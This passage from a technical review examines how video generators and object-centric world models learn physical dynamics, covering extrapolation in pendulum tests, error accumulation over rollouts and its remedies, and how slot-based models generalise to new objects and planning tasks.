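Most of the lamp tests don't go far outside the training range. The 400 unseen cases include new earthquake records and new buildings, but of the same kind as in training, and the strength of gravity never changes. Lengths run from 0.70 to 1.76 metres, about 14 per cent below the shortest in training and 17 per cent above the longest. The period depends on the square root of the length, so it goes only 7 or 8 per cent outside its training range. A release from 60 degrees is unusual for the training data, but some training windows contain swings beyond 45 degrees.

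These steps are much smaller than those in Kang and colleagues' Box2D tests, where speeds went up to 50 per cent above the training maximum. Still, the lamp results are hard to explain as copying the nearest training case. In every test with a length outside the training range, the motion generated by Wan, HunyuanVideo and Helios implied a length that was also outside the range, on the correct side. Wan's median error was at most 6.3 per cent, well below the distance to the nearest training length.

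Pretraining accounts for part of the difference. The researchers also trained two small models on the same videos without a pretrained generator. On 120 validation cases, these models had about half of Wan's error, and both passed the third-tier test when they saw two seconds of history. But their implied lengths went beyond the training range in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, compared with all 36 for Wan. When the first frame showed three lamps, both drew a single lamp in the middle, as in every training video. So a model can learn the sine term from scratch, and pretraining added the ability to apply it to unfamiliar pictures.

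That doesn't fully settle the question, because a pretrained generator still failed outside the training range when Kang and colleagues trained it further on plain discs. One possible reason for the difference is that the lamp study froze the original weights, which may have preserved more of what the generators had learned in pretraining. The lamp task is also easier in some respects, because a lamp swings back and forth over the same small area and the model receives the ceiling's movement throughout.

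### Generators without the extra training

Unadapted generators give less favourable results. *Motion Without State* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them, including Wan 2.2 and Cosmos 3 Nano, on scenes of a ball about to roll along a drawn track. In 43 of 49 cases, the ball cleared a barrier higher than its starting point, which conservation of energy rules out.

A real ball's speed depends on how much height it has lost since its release, but in the generated videos it depended mainly on the slope over roughly the last 0.1 to 0.75 seconds. Apparent gravity was also 5.6 to 7.3 times as strong in 3-second clips as in 8-second ones, because the models stretched the event to fit the clip's length. Stretching it in exact proportion would give a ratio of (8/3)², or 7.1. The lamp results therefore show what these generators can learn from a few thousand well-chosen videos, not what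 they already do.

Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Flip Test* that such generators fail mainly in reading the state. They made pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes, such as a box resting just short of the point where it tips off a table and a box just past it. A model passes a pair only if it gets both outcomes right, so random guessing scores 25 per cent. The best of 11 generators averaged 18.3 per cent, because the models usually produced the same outcome for both pictures. In a separate test with many intermediate positions, the generated outcomes hardly depended on the position, even far from the tipping point.

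A language model that wrote code to measure the pictures solved 93.3 per cent of the real-world pairs. Giving it a physics engine changed only 4 of 761 predictions. When the prompt described what would happen, the video generators' best score rose from 18.3 to 73.7 per cent, so they could often draw the right outcome.

This shows that the pictures contain the necessary information and that the physics is easy once someone has measured the overhang. It is weaker evidence that the generators know the physics, because a generator that measured the overhang exactly but didn't know when a box tips over would fail in the same way. A cleaner test would give the generator the measurement without the outcome.

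### Missing velocity and hidden friction

Some models can't estimate the state correctly because of their design. *Frozen in a Frame* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that compress each frame into a code and predict the next code. A single frame without motion blur doesn't show an object's velocity, so a code computed from that frame can't contain it, however large the encoder. If a ball is equally likely to be moving left or right at the same speed, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of the two futures, which is a ball that stays where it is.

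A released model, tested on pairs of scenes with identical positions and opposite velocities, got the direction right 47.5 per cent of the time, no better than chance, even though the true paths moved more than 230 pixels apart. The model was then given a second code, computed from the differences between successive frames. In a task that required stopping at a target, its final distance from the target was 55 per cent smaller for a pendulum and 64 per cent smaller for a cart balancing a pole than that of a model that saw one frame at a time. In an early version of the study, a baseline with three past frames did well enough to hide this advantage, so a short history probably provides much of the same benefit.

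Having several frames doesn't guarantee a good estimate of the starting velocity either. *FORCE* (2026) examines a slot-based video model in which the estimated velocity was wrong by 64.8 per cent of its true size. Optical flow, which tracks how pixels shift between frames, gave an error of 66.7 per cent. An estimate from the slot vectors was wrong by 99 per cent, hardly better than assuming that nothing moved.

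Some properties that govern motion are harder to see than velocity. In *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) argue that world models continue motion without representing the forces behind it. They define the *imagined kinematic-consistency error* as the average squared gap between each predicted state and a simple continuation of the previous state, for example at constant velocity. When objects collide or feet slip, this error should change with the physical conditions.

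DreamerV3 trains an agent inside a learned model. In tests with a simulated two-legged walker, floor friction ranged from 0.1 to 1.7, and the agent's walking collapsed at the slippery end. The error in the real simulator rose as friction fell, but the error in the model's rollouts stayed flat, even when the training data covered the whole range of friction.

The measure's name can mislead. A model that merely continued the motion would score zero, whereas DreamerV3's error was about 180 times the simulator's over 16 steps. The only evidence for the argument is that the error didn't change with friction. The model also received only five observations before it began predicting. These covered 125 milliseconds, less than one stride, which may be too short to tell a slippery floor from a rough one. If so, the model misjudged the conditions rather than learning the wrong law. Schäfer and colleagues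 acknowledge this limit and propose giving the model the friction directly.

### How errors grow during a rollout

Suppose the learned law is nearly right. Let S(z) be the true next state after z, and Ŝ(z) the model's prediction of it. Two assumptions are enough to bound the error. The first is that the model's error after one step from a true state is at most ε. The second is that one step of the model multiplies the difference between two inputs by at most L, so |Ŝ(a) − Ŝ(b)| ≤ L|a − b|. L is called a *Lipschitz constant* of Ŝ.

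Write z(t) for the true state, ẑ(t) for the state in the rollout and e(t) for the distance between them. Then

e(t+1) = |S(z) − Ŝ(ẑ)| ≤ |S(z) − Ŝ(z)| + |Ŝ(z) − Ŝ(ẑ)| ≤ ε + L e(t)

If the rollout starts from the exact state, the error is at most ε after one step, ε + Lε after two and ε(1 + L + L²) after three. Summing the series for T steps gives

e(T) ≤ ε(L^T − 1)/(L − 1)

or simply Tε when L is 1. If the starting state was wrong by e(0), the bound gains a further term, L^T e(0). The law, the state and the rollout thus each have their own quantity: ε, e(0) and L.

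A rollout of 42 steps covers 1.75 seconds of video at 24 frames per second. With L = 1, the error bound over that rollout is 42ε. With L = 1.1, it is about 538ε, and an error in the starting state can grow up to 55-fold. With L = 0.9, old errors shrink with each step, and the total never exceeds 10ε.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) already derives a bound of this kind for models used in planning. *SJEPA* (2026) states the version with the starting error, and *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) proves a close variant by induction. The bound is a worst case, because real errors can cancel. If the errors at each step were random and independent and L were 1, the total error would typically grow like the square root of T, to about 6.5ε after 42 steps. The assumption about L is also hard to check, because it has to hold wherever the rollout strays,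 and the training data don't constrain the network there.

In the lamp study, the models' error grew almost linearly with the number of two-second windows, even though the true equation shrinks a small error to 0.96 to 0.98 of its size over each window. The error grew partly because each window made the swing lag, by about 5 to 8 milliseconds for most models, and nearly all of that lag carried over to the next window. Replacing the models' own history with the true one removed 61 to 76 per cent of the horizontal error after the first window. Redrawing the history as clean frames, with the lamp in the same wrong positions, made almost no difference, so the problem was the motion and not a gradual loss of picture quality.

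A system can also amplify errors for a while even if they eventually die out. Suppose that at each step the velocity error is multiplied by 0.9, and the new position error is 0.9 times the old one plus the old velocity error. An initial velocity error of 1 then causes a position error that climbs to about 3.9 after nine or ten steps before it fades. By then, a nonlinear simulator may have left its training range. Pervez and Locatello (2026), in *Controlling Transient Amplification Improves Long-horizon Rollouts*, identify this effect in neural simulators and add a training penalty to reduce it. After training on trajectories of a few hundred steps, their models stayed within familiar conditions for thousands of steps, from starting points where unpenalised models diverged.

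Another option is to predict the final state in one jump. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) points out that this prevents the model's errors from feeding back into later predictions, but that the function becomes harder to learn as the jump gets longer. A jump also doesn't correct errors in the starting state. In a chaotic system, the true motion magnifies small differences, so these errors grow even under a perfect law.

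### Noise, longer training rollouts and their cost

Adding random errors to the inputs, as Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues did, is the remedy that needs the least computation, since the model still trains on one step at a time. Liu and colleagues used it on their planetary orbits, adding noise of size σ to every past position while keeping the target exact. They gave the trained network 50 true positions and let it generate the next 50. Without noise in training, the first errors were small but grew quickly, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Predictions were best at σ = 0.1, since less noise left the rollout unstable and more obscured the signal.

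Noise distorts the learned law, because the network learns an average of the law over nearby positions. In these orbits, gravity changes fastest at the closest approach to the sun, a distance of 0.1, which is the same size as the best noise level. The right amount of noise also differs between problems. *Differentiable Graph Neural Network Simulator for the Back-Analysis of Post-Liquefaction Residual Strength* (2026), which simulates flowing soil, uses velocity noise of 0.067 metres per second for its large model and 0.020 for its small one, chosen from the spread of velocities in each dataset.

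Random noise is also a poor imitation of a model's real errors. *TRACE* (2026) explains that in a simulator of granular material, the model's errors are correlated across neighbouring particles and from one step to the next, whereas the added noise is independent. A lamp that lags a little more in every window shows this kind of correlated error. *TRACE* therefore adds a second training stage, which lets the simulator run freely until it has drifted and then penalises its errors over the following steps.

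Training a model on its own outputs can greatly reduce its errors. *Autoregressive deep learning for real-time simulation of soft tissue dynamics* (2026) describes a model for practising brain surgery that received its own predictions in place of the true states more and more often during training. Its rollout error fell from 1.90 to 0.35, and its average maximum error from 6.68 to 3.50 millimetres. *Predicting Sparse Observables in Parameterized Unsteady Flows Using Coarse-Mesh Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes training with both input noise and gradually longer rollouts.

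These methods can make single steps less accurate. *Small Models, Strong Priors* (2026) compares several of them on simulators of physical fields. All of them reduced error build-up compared with teacher forcing, but the version that ran several steps and trained only on the last one lost the most one-step accuracy. Lengthening its rollouts from four steps to eight made it worse at both short and long range. Gradually mixing in the model's own predictions worked better.

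Training on rollouts takes more computation for diffusion models, which include most video generators. *Bias-Constrained Diffusion Schedules for PDE Emulations* (2026) explains that each predicted step requires the whole chain of noise-removal passes. With 50 passes per step, a ten-step training rollout would need 500 passes through the network before the error at the last step could be computed. The lamp study suggests a way to partly reduce this computation, since its models needed only two passes per window. The researchers recommend training on the models' own histories but did not try it.

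### Plausible trajectories with the wrong energies

Small errors can matter even without a rollout to magnify them. Nishi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling*, trained diffusion models that generate a whole trajectory at once. One learned the motion of a double pendulum from examples with energies spread evenly between 5 and 40, and another learned paths through a maze with lengths spread evenly over a fixed range. Each generated trajectory looked plausible, but as a group the pendulum trajectories had too much energy and the maze paths were too long.

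Nishi and colleagues measure the mismatch by total variation, the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions equal. For the pendulum it was between 0.136 and 0.164 over three training runs, and for the maze between 0.361 and 0.431. For the training data, it was about 0.04 in both cases.

This happens because errors in either direction shift the measured quantity the same way. The program estimates the pendulum's angular velocity from positions 0.02 seconds apart, so an error of 0.01 radians in one position changes the velocity by 0.5 radians per second. Energy depends on the square of the velocity, so when the pendulum is hardly moving, errors of +0.5 and −0.5 both increase the estimated energy. Similarly, a small wobble to either side makes a straight path longer.

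To check this explanation, they perturbed the training trajectories by swapping short pieces for similar pieces from other examples and adding some random noise, then measured the resulting energies and lengths. For the pendulum, the distribution was within 0.046 to 0.057 of the trained model's. They had matched the size of the perturbations to the model's overall error, so this wasn't a pure forecast, but they didn't use the direction of the model's errors. In a simpler test system, most of the mismatch remained when they trained for longer, used a wider network or changed the sampling method.

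They then tried three remedies. The table gives the total variation over three training runs, with lower values better.

| Remedy | Double pendulum | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.136–0.164 | 0.361–0.431 |
| Show under-represented cases more often | 0.422–0.672 | 0.115–0.199 |
| Give the model the desired energy or length | 0.174–0.200 | 0.136–0.161 |
| Change the coordinates the model works in | 0.026–0.029 | 0.022–0.026 |

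The first remedy didn't work for the pendulum but more than halved the mismatch in the maze, although Nishi and colleagues describe it as ineffective. The last remedy rearranges the training trajectories in an artificial space so that neighbouring points have a balanced mix of energies or lengths, which corrects the distribution almost completely. However, it turns each generated point back into motion by picking a stored trajectory near it, so it can reproduce the mix of energies in the training data but can't supply a motion that the data lack.

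## Models that represent a scene as separate objects

In the clips that video generators produced for PHYRE, objects often vanished or changed shape, and new combinations of familiar objects caused far more errors than combinations seen in training. Unlike those generators, slot models have a built-in representation of separate objects, which their designers expect to help most with new combinations.

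The 70 sets of four objects in Kang and colleagues' PHYRE experiment contain only 28 different pairs, and the smallest training collection, with six sets, included every pair. If objects affect each other only two at a time, a model that learned how each pair behaves and applied that to any scene could have done much better than the video generator did with the same data.

A slot model tries to do this by applying the same network to every slot. Zidan and colleagues list better generalisation to new arrangements as one strength of object-based models, and computation that grows with the square of the number of objects as one weakness. For example, 7 slots have 42 ordered pairs, and 70 slots have 4,830.

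The argument works only if three conditions are met. Each slot must represent a single object, and the same one throughout. An object's appearance must not affect its predicted motion, unless it reveals a physical property such as size. The same motion rule must also be correct for every slot.

### When a slot stops holding one object

Slot attention tends to give each object its own slot but doesn't guarantee it. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Slot-JEPA* that one slot may hold several objects or only part of one.

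A model that separates objects correctly in its training data can fail to do so when objects look unfamiliar. *Generalization properties of contrastive world models* (Ramakrishnan, Cotton and colleagues, 2024) studied C-SWM, a 2019 model that gives each object its own vector and uses a graph network to predict how the vectors change. In the simplest test, five shapes sat on a 5-by-5 grid and each action moved one of them by one cell. The model's predictions were perfect on scenes like those in training. The researchers then gave some shapes colours or forms that the model had never seen, or new combinations of familiar colours and forms.

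Predictions one step ahead stayed close to the in-distribution level of accuracy, especially when only one object had changed. Predictions five or ten steps ahead were considerably worse, and changing more objects made them worse still. This happened because the encoder stopped separating the objects. Each of its output maps responded to one object on familiar scenes, but a single map covered several on changed scenes. An action that moved one object therefore altered the vectors of several.

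The rule for moving a shape by one cell doesn't depend on its colour, so the physics stayed the same in this test. The model's vectors no longer matched the same objects consistently. The model also did badly on altered scenes of 3D blocks and of three bodies attracting each other by gravity. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested only this one object-based architecture, on simple synthetic images, whereas many newer encoders start from features pretrained on large image collections.

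In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) measured how much slot quality matters with these newer encoders. Their main task was Push-T, in which a round pusher has to move a T-shaped block into a target position. They trained the same kind of predictor on slots from several training stages of an encoder called SlotContrast, then used each predictor to plan the pusher's movements. Planning success had correlations of 0.96 and 0.94 with two standard measures of how well slots match objects.

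The correlations probably overstate the effect of the slots. A version with better slots has also trained for longer, so its features may have improved in other ways. An older encoder, VideoSAUR, produces poor slots that split the pusher and the block into several parts and mix them with the background. Planning with a predictor trained on these slots still succeeded in 74.7 per cent of cases, compared with 84.7 per cent with SlotContrast.

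The quality measures can also be misleading. In a second task, a robot arm moved a small cube, and the scores were high from the start because the arm is large and easy to separate. The cube hardly affected the scores, even though the task is about moving it. The task is also a weak test, since random movements succeeded 48 per cent of the time.

Even when each slot holds a whole object, prediction can also fail if the objects switch slots between frames. Suppose slot A holds a red ball and slot B a blue one, and the encoder swaps them in the next frame. The change in slot A is now the difference between the two balls rather than the red ball's motion, so a predictor that estimates velocity from that change will predict a meaningless direction for the ball. VideoSAUR doesn't guarantee that each object keeps its slot, so a planner that compares the predicted scene with the goal has to search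 for the best pairing of predicted and goal slots at every step. With four slots, there are 24 possible pairings. SlotContrast avoids this search by adding a training term that keeps each slot consistent between consecutive frames.

*GOLeWM* learns its slots and its dynamics together. A linear readout recovered more information from these slots than from a single vector for the whole scene. Most of the variation was in the slots that followed moving objects. But the planner still compares slots by their position in the list, and the paper leaves a better way of matching them to future work.

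### Colour and speed in the same vector

Representing each object separately doesn't separate that object's properties from one another. In the tests where Kang and colleagues' video models prioritised colour over speed, each scene contained a single ball. A slot encoder would put that ball in one slot, which would encode both its colour and its speed. If every blue ball in training were fast, the predictor could learn to associate blue with high speed as easily from the slot as from pixels.

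The problem can arise even without a misleading correlation. Suppose a slot stores two numbers, a = v + c and b = v − c, where v is the ball's speed and c is a code for its colour. The speed is (a + b)/2 for a ball of any colour. If every training ball has c = 0.5, then a − 0.5 gives the same answer on all the training data. A model that learns the second formula will predict a speed of 2.5 for a ball of a new colour, with c = 1, moving at speed 2, even though the slot contains enough information to recover the correct speed.

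*Learning Disentangled Representation in Object-Centric Models for Visual Dynamics Prediction via Transformers* (Gandhi, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) introduces DisFormer, a model designed to represent each object's properties separately. DisFormer cuts each object out of the image. Several smaller vectors, called blocks, then compete for the object's features, as slots compete for parts of an image. Each block must be a weighted average of a few learned "concept" vectors, which limits what it can store. A transformer predicts the future of all the blocks. The control, DenseFormer, is the same model with one undivided vector per object.

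The tests used new combinations of familiar properties. In one dataset, three bouncing balls always had different colours in training but could share colours in the test. In the other, OBJ3D, the sphere that rolls into the scene was always rubber in training and metal in the test. The table gives pixel error for the balls and LPIPS, a measure of perceived image difference, for OBJ3D. Lower is better for both.

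| Model | Balls, familiar | Balls, new colours | OBJ3D, familiar | OBJ3D, metal sphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotFormer | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.083 | 0.153 |
| GSWM (an earlier object model) | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.10 | 0.155 |
| DenseFormer | 0.013 | 0.029 | 0.091 | 0.13 |
| DisFormer | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.075 | 0.11 |

The ball results support the idea of blocks, since the error of the undivided version more than doubled while DisFormer's didn't change. SlotFormer's error rose only from 0.016 to 0.017 in this setting, although Gandhi and colleagues describe a significant drop in its performance. SlotFormer was less accurate than DisFormer on both sets.

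The results on OBJ3D are less clear. DisFormer had the lowest error on both versions, but the metal sphere raised its error by 47 per cent, against 43 per cent for DenseFormer. The blocks may therefore have improved general accuracy more than transfer. LPIPS also compares pictures, so a model could move the metal sphere correctly and still score badly for drawing it poorly. The table doesn't show how much of the increase came from wrong motion.

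Gandhi and colleagues tested what the blocks contained by training small classifiers to predict each property from them. In the ball dataset, one block held all the colour information and other blocks held position. In OBJ3D, size and shape remained mixed. On another set of bouncing shapes, increasing the number of blocks from five to seven raised the pixel error from 0.022 to 0.027.

### Objects that change before anything touches them

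A model can also be designed to represent position and appearance separately. In *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025) present DLPWM, which describes each object by separate entries for its position, depth, scale, transparency and visual features. They trained it on simulated scenes in which a robot arm lifts objects of three shapes and three colours. Seven of the nine combinations appeared in training and the other two only in the test.

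On images, the model's LPIPS error over 15 predicted steps rose only slightly, from 0.11 for familiar combinations to 0.118 for new ones. DreamerV3, which represents the whole scene in one state, scored 0.122 and 0.118 respectively. The new combinations were no harder for DreamerV3, so this test gives no evidence that separate objects helped.

The researchers then trained a controller on each model's predictions for a cube-lifting task. The controllers that used DLPWM learned to reach the cube within the first 100,000 steps but struggled to grasp and lift it, and did worse overall than the one that used DreamerV3. To find out why, they tracked the cube's entries around 39 moments of contact. Position, scale and visual features all shifted at contact, which is reasonable because the arm moves the cube. They also shifted during the ten frames before contact, when the arm was only nearby.

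This is a serious fault in a dynamics model. If a cube's recorded position changes when an arm approaches, the training data will show the arm moving the cube without touching it, and an accurate predictor will learn this false effect. Ferraro and colleagues think that these shifts made the controller unstable, but they didn't test this by removing the shifts. They propose smoothing out the shifts by giving the controller a running average of each object's description. The comparison also used only two random seeds.

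### Attention between every pair of slots

Even if its slots represent objects perfectly, a model still needs a good rule for how objects affect each other. SlotFormer applies the same transformer to every slot, so in one sense it uses one rule for all objects. But its attention connects every slot to every other slot, and attention doesn't combine influences the way forces combine.

The interaction network of Battaglia and colleagues adds up the effects of other objects, so if one neighbour contributes an effect of 1, two identical neighbours contribute 2. Attention instead computes a weighted average, with weights that add up to one. Two identical neighbours each get a weight of one half, so the result is still 1.

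Irrelevant objects also change the result. Suppose a ball's slot assigns a matching score of 3 to the object about to hit it and 0 to everything else. With two distant objects also in the scene, softmax gives the approaching object 91 per cent of the weight. With five, it gives 80 per cent, although nothing near the ball has changed. Later layers can correct for both effects, but they learn to do so only for the numbers of objects in the training data.

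There is little evidence on how slot models cope with more objects than they saw in training. Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which object-based models did transfer to new numbers of objects, but a separate detector had already divided the image into objects, the step that failed in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' own tests. Gandhi and colleagues followed the usual practice on CLEVRER, a set of synthetic collision videos, and removed test clips in which new objects enter during the prediction. *GOLeWM* leaves varying or larger numbers of objects to future work, as do Nazirjonov and colleagues.

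Most of these models also fix the number of slots in advance. Given eight objects, an encoder with seven slots must merge two or ignore one before the predictor runs. A failure with more objects could therefore come from either the encoder or the attention, and finding out which would require testing the predictor on correct slots.

### Choosing from a small set of rules

One response to these problems is to restrict what passes between slots. Nguyen, Mansouri and colleagues (2023), in *Reusable Slotwise Mechanisms*, replace SlotFormer's single transformer with a set of small networks, or mechanisms, and let the model choose one of them for each object at each step. They use seven mechanisms for the OBJ3D and CLEVRER videos and five for PHYRE. The encoder and decoder are the same pretrained ones that SlotFormer uses. The model updates the slots one after another, repeating four steps for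 each:

1. **Summarise the scene.** An attention layer reads all the slots from the recent past and compresses them into one vector, which Nguyen and colleagues call the central contextual information.
2. **Choose a mechanism.** A small network takes this summary and the slot in question, and picks exactly one mechanism.
3. **Predict the change.** The chosen mechanism takes the same two inputs and outputs how the slot will change.
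4. **Update the slot.** The model adds the change to the slot and stores the result, so the summary for the next slot already includes it.

When a red ball is about to hit a green one, the model may update the red ball first and select a collision mechanism for it. The summary the model uses to update the green ball then includes the red ball's new state. In a variant that selected mechanisms for all the slots at once, image quality stayed good but some of the motion was wrong.

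The summary draws on every slot, so a distant object can still affect the prediction, but the bottleneck restricts how much information about the other objects gets through. Neural Production Systems, one of the baselines, limits interaction more strictly because each of its rules combines one slot with just one other.

Nguyen and colleagues inspected which mechanism the model chose in one PHYRE puzzle. They could describe four of the five mechanisms as collision, sideways movement, falling and staying still, but the fifth had no clear use. The "staying still" mechanism helps in a long rollout because predicting zero change adds no error for an object at rest.

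A model that represents a scene as separate objects can fit their motion without capturing its laws. For example, a ball thrown sideways moves horizontally and falls at the same time, and one equation covers both. A model that switches between a sideways rule and a falling rule has instead divided the training trajectories into types. This division may be useful for new arrangements of objects, but it needn't hold at new speeds or under different gravity.

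When the researchers hid the summary during the second step, the model gave four of five objects the same mechanism. When they hid it only during the third step, the model could choose the right mechanism and still send the object in the wrong direction. Choosing a mechanism at random made the launched ball leave the scene early.

### Planning in seen and unseen puzzles

The main test of transfer was planning in PHYRE. In each puzzle, the player chooses the size and position of a red ball so that a green object ends up touching a blue or purple one. The dynamics model predicts what will happen for 10,000 placements, and a classifier trained on those predictions ranks the placements by how likely they are to work. The score is the area under the curve of success against number of attempts, up to 100 attempts.

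Each puzzle comes from a template. The first test used new puzzles from templates that the model had seen in training. The second used puzzles from new templates, with different background objects and different sizes.

| Model | Seen templates | Unseen templates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable Slotwise Mechanisms | 82.9 | 57.4 | 25.5 |
| SwitchFormer | 78.3 | 48.4 | 29.9 |
| SlotFormer | 76.4 | 42.5 | 33.9 |
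| Neural Production Systems | 80.5 | 42.6 | 37.9 |

Nguyen and colleagues' model beat SlotFormer by 6.5 points on seen templates and by 14.9 on unseen ones, where the arrangement of the puzzle was new. It kept 69 per cent of its score when moved from seen to unseen templates, while SlotFormer kept 56 per cent. Every model in the table still lost at least 25 points on unseen templates.

Neural Production Systems, which limits interaction most strictly, came second on seen templates but had the largest gap between seen and unseen templates. SwitchFormer keeps SlotFormer's unrestricted attention but sends each slot to one of several networks, and it beat SlotFormer by 5.9 points on unseen templates. These baseline results suggest that having several rules to choose from may matter as much for transfer as limiting which slots influence each other.

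The size of the advantage is uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues couldn't reproduce SlotFormer's published result on seen templates, even with the released model. They got 76.4, which is 5.6 points lower, so the published score was about 82.0, almost level with their own model's 82.9. A discrepancy of that size is too small to fully explain the 14.9-point lead on unseen templates. However, the classifier that ranks the placements has a different architecture for each model, so some of the difference could come from the classifiers rather than from the predicted motion.

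All the PHYRE templates obey the same physics. Nguyen and colleagues also tried a harder shift, in which an object behaves differently. The blue object was always a fixed floor in training, but in the test it could be a ball that falls and rolls like the red and green ones. The model predicted the blue ball's motion roughly correctly but distorted its shape.

This case is interesting because blue objects had always stayed still, so a model that relied on colour would have left the ball hanging. But the only evidence is example pictures, with no scores or comparison with SlotFormer, so it is unclear how often the model succeeds. Gravity and the collision rules were also unchanged, so the test shows at most that the model can apply familiar rules to an object that used to follow a different one.

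### Hiding an object from the predictor

Later work has changed the training task rather than the network. Because collisions are rare, a predictor can often get a low loss by continuing each object's own motion and ignoring the others. *Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) makes this harder by hiding one or more objects' slots in the recent past during training. The first time step stays visible so the network can identify the missing object. The network must then work out the hidden object's path from the other objects, as well as predict the future of every slot.

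*Object-level masking* hides an object's path during training and has the network predict it. If a red ball's path is hidden but the path of the blue ball it struck is visible, the blue ball's sudden turn shows roughly where the red ball must have been. A network that ignores the blue ball can't use this information, so its loss is higher. Nothing is hidden at test time.

They tested it on CLEVRER, a set of videos with questions, some of them counterfactual, such as what would happen if one object were absent. The dynamics model extends each video by predicting slots, and a separate network answers the questions from them. With VideoSAUR slots, accuracy on counterfactual questions rose from 47.7 per cent with no masking to 68.8 per cent with four of the seven slots hidden. With SAVi slots, it was 41.1 per cent with no masking, 60.2 per cent with two slots hidden and 34.1 per cent with four.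 SlotFormer reached 47.3 per cent.

The largest gain is substantial, but the best amount to hide depends heavily on the encoder. In the test, the dynamics model predicts how the real video continues, and the question-answering network infers the answers from the predicted slots, so the dynamics model doesn't have to simulate a scene with an object removed. Higher accuracy is therefore evidence that the predicted slots contain more information about interactions, but it doesn't show that the model could predict the altered scene.

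Nam and colleagues also used the model for planning in Push-T, where slots alone made planning less successful. DINO-WM, a model that predicts a grid of 196 image patches, succeeded in 91.3 per cent of cases. When the researchers gave the same predictor slots instead of patches, success fell to 60.7 per cent. Changing the training objective raised it to 76.0 per cent, and masking raised it to 88.7 per cent. The final model planned faster than DINO-WM because its input was about 1 per cent of the size (768 numbers instead of 75,264). It took 673 seconds to plan 50 cases, compared with 5,763 for DINO-WM.

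Nazirjonov and colleagues doubt that the masking taught this model about interactions, and conclude that it made up for weak slots. With VideoSAUR's poorly separated slots, hiding one slot raised planning success from 73.3 to 85.3 per cent when the model also received the robot's own position as a number, but lowered success from 74.7 to 52.0 per cent without that input. With SlotContrast's cleaner slots and no position input, the model succeeded in 84.7 per cent of cases without masking, 72.0 per cent with one slot hidden and 34.0 per cent with two.

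The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. Several objects collide in CLEVRER, so a model can often infer a hidden object's path from the others. Push-T has only a pusher and a block, so when one is hidden, the model has little to infer its path from. Nazirjonov and colleagues didn't test CLEVRER, and masking may well teach a model something useful in crowded scenes.

### Prediction, influence and sparse attention

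In *Causal-JEPA*, Nam and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the best predictor of a hidden object must use the smallest set of other variables that contains all the available information about it. Despite the name, they state that this set needn't contain the object's true causes. For example, if two balls are dropped at the same moment, either ball's height reveals the other's, so a network trained with masking should learn to use it, although neither ball affects the other. If someone then holds one ball still, the network might predict that the other also stops in mid-air.

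*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) points out that splitting a state into objects isn't the same as modelling how an intervention changes it. A passive recording can show that two events occur together without showing what would happen if someone prevented one of them.

*Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) trains a model directly on interventions. The method saves the full state of a simulator and runs it forward twice, once with an action and once with a reference action, which is usually to do nothing. The model learns to predict the difference between the two futures, which is the effect of the action. When both methods used the same VideoSAUR slots for Push-T, *Do-JEPA* had 30 per cent lower prediction error than Resani and Shi's version of object-level masking, and 12 per cent lower error on the action's effect.

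Another of their experiments shows that limiting the number of connections in a model doesn't identify which connections are real. They built an artificial system with four objects arranged in a ring and three irrelevant variables that had moved together with the action in training. The model had to work out which object each action affected. Its design allowed the action to enter only one slot, but in every test case it entered an irrelevant one. When the researchers also trained the model on which variable responded first, it found the right object in 99.95 per cent of cases.

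Even such training data can be ambiguous if the frames are too far apart in time. If a push travels from A to B to C between two frames, the data look the same as if A had pushed both B and C directly. When Resani and Shi let four such stages pass between frames, the model's accuracy at identifying direct links fell from 0.999 to 0.337, where 1 is perfect, but its prediction error hardly changed. The method also needs a simulator that can save and restore its state exactly, so it can't be applied directly to real recordings.

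### Fixed slots and moving masks

Wen and colleagues take the separation of appearance and motion further than earlier slot models. Slot-JEPA extracts 16 slots from a few reference frames and keeps them fixed while the model plans. For each new frame, it calculates only how much of each slot is present in every small patch of the image:

patch n ≈ m₁ₙs₁ + m₂ₙs₂ + … + m₁₆ₙs₁₆

Here s₁ to s₁₆ are the fixed slots, and the m values for each patch add up to one. For each slot, the values across all patches form a mask, which shows where that slot's content is. If a red ball rolls to the right, its slot stays the same and its mask moves right. The model therefore predicts masks instead of complete object descriptions.

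This prevents the model from changing a ball's colour by mistake, an error similar to the one Kang and colleagues' generators made when they turned red rings into red balls. Colour can still affect the predicted motion because the predictor receives each mask multiplied by its slot vector, so the model could learn a rule such as "blue means fast".

The predictor has two branches. One tracks each slot's mask over time, and the other processes the whole scene to capture interactions. A final network combines them. The model can also use earlier transitions from the same environment that resemble the current one, not just the last few frames. The design does not limit which objects can influence each other.

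For planning, Wen and colleagues measure how far the material in the predicted mask would have to move to form the goal mask. When the two masks don't overlap, a pixel-by-pixel difference gives the same score to a ball slightly too far away and one on the other side of the room. Without the distance measure, success fell from 96 to 90 per cent on an unseen maze and from 58 to 50 per cent on unseen object shapes. Part of the model's planning success therefore comes from this measure and not from better predictions of motion.

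### New layouts, new shapes and new physics

Wen and colleagues tested three kinds of planar task, first in familiar settings and then with something changed. Moving the walls reduced success only a little, from 100 per cent in both the two-room and maze tasks to 90 and 96 per cent respectively. The models had much more trouble when the shape of the object in Push-T changed. The table gives success rates for models that received only a picture of the goal.

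| Model | Familiar T-shaped block | Unseen shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Slot-JEPA | 92% | 58% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 58% | 46% |
| LeWM | 88% | 30% |
| DINO-WM | 74% | 28% |

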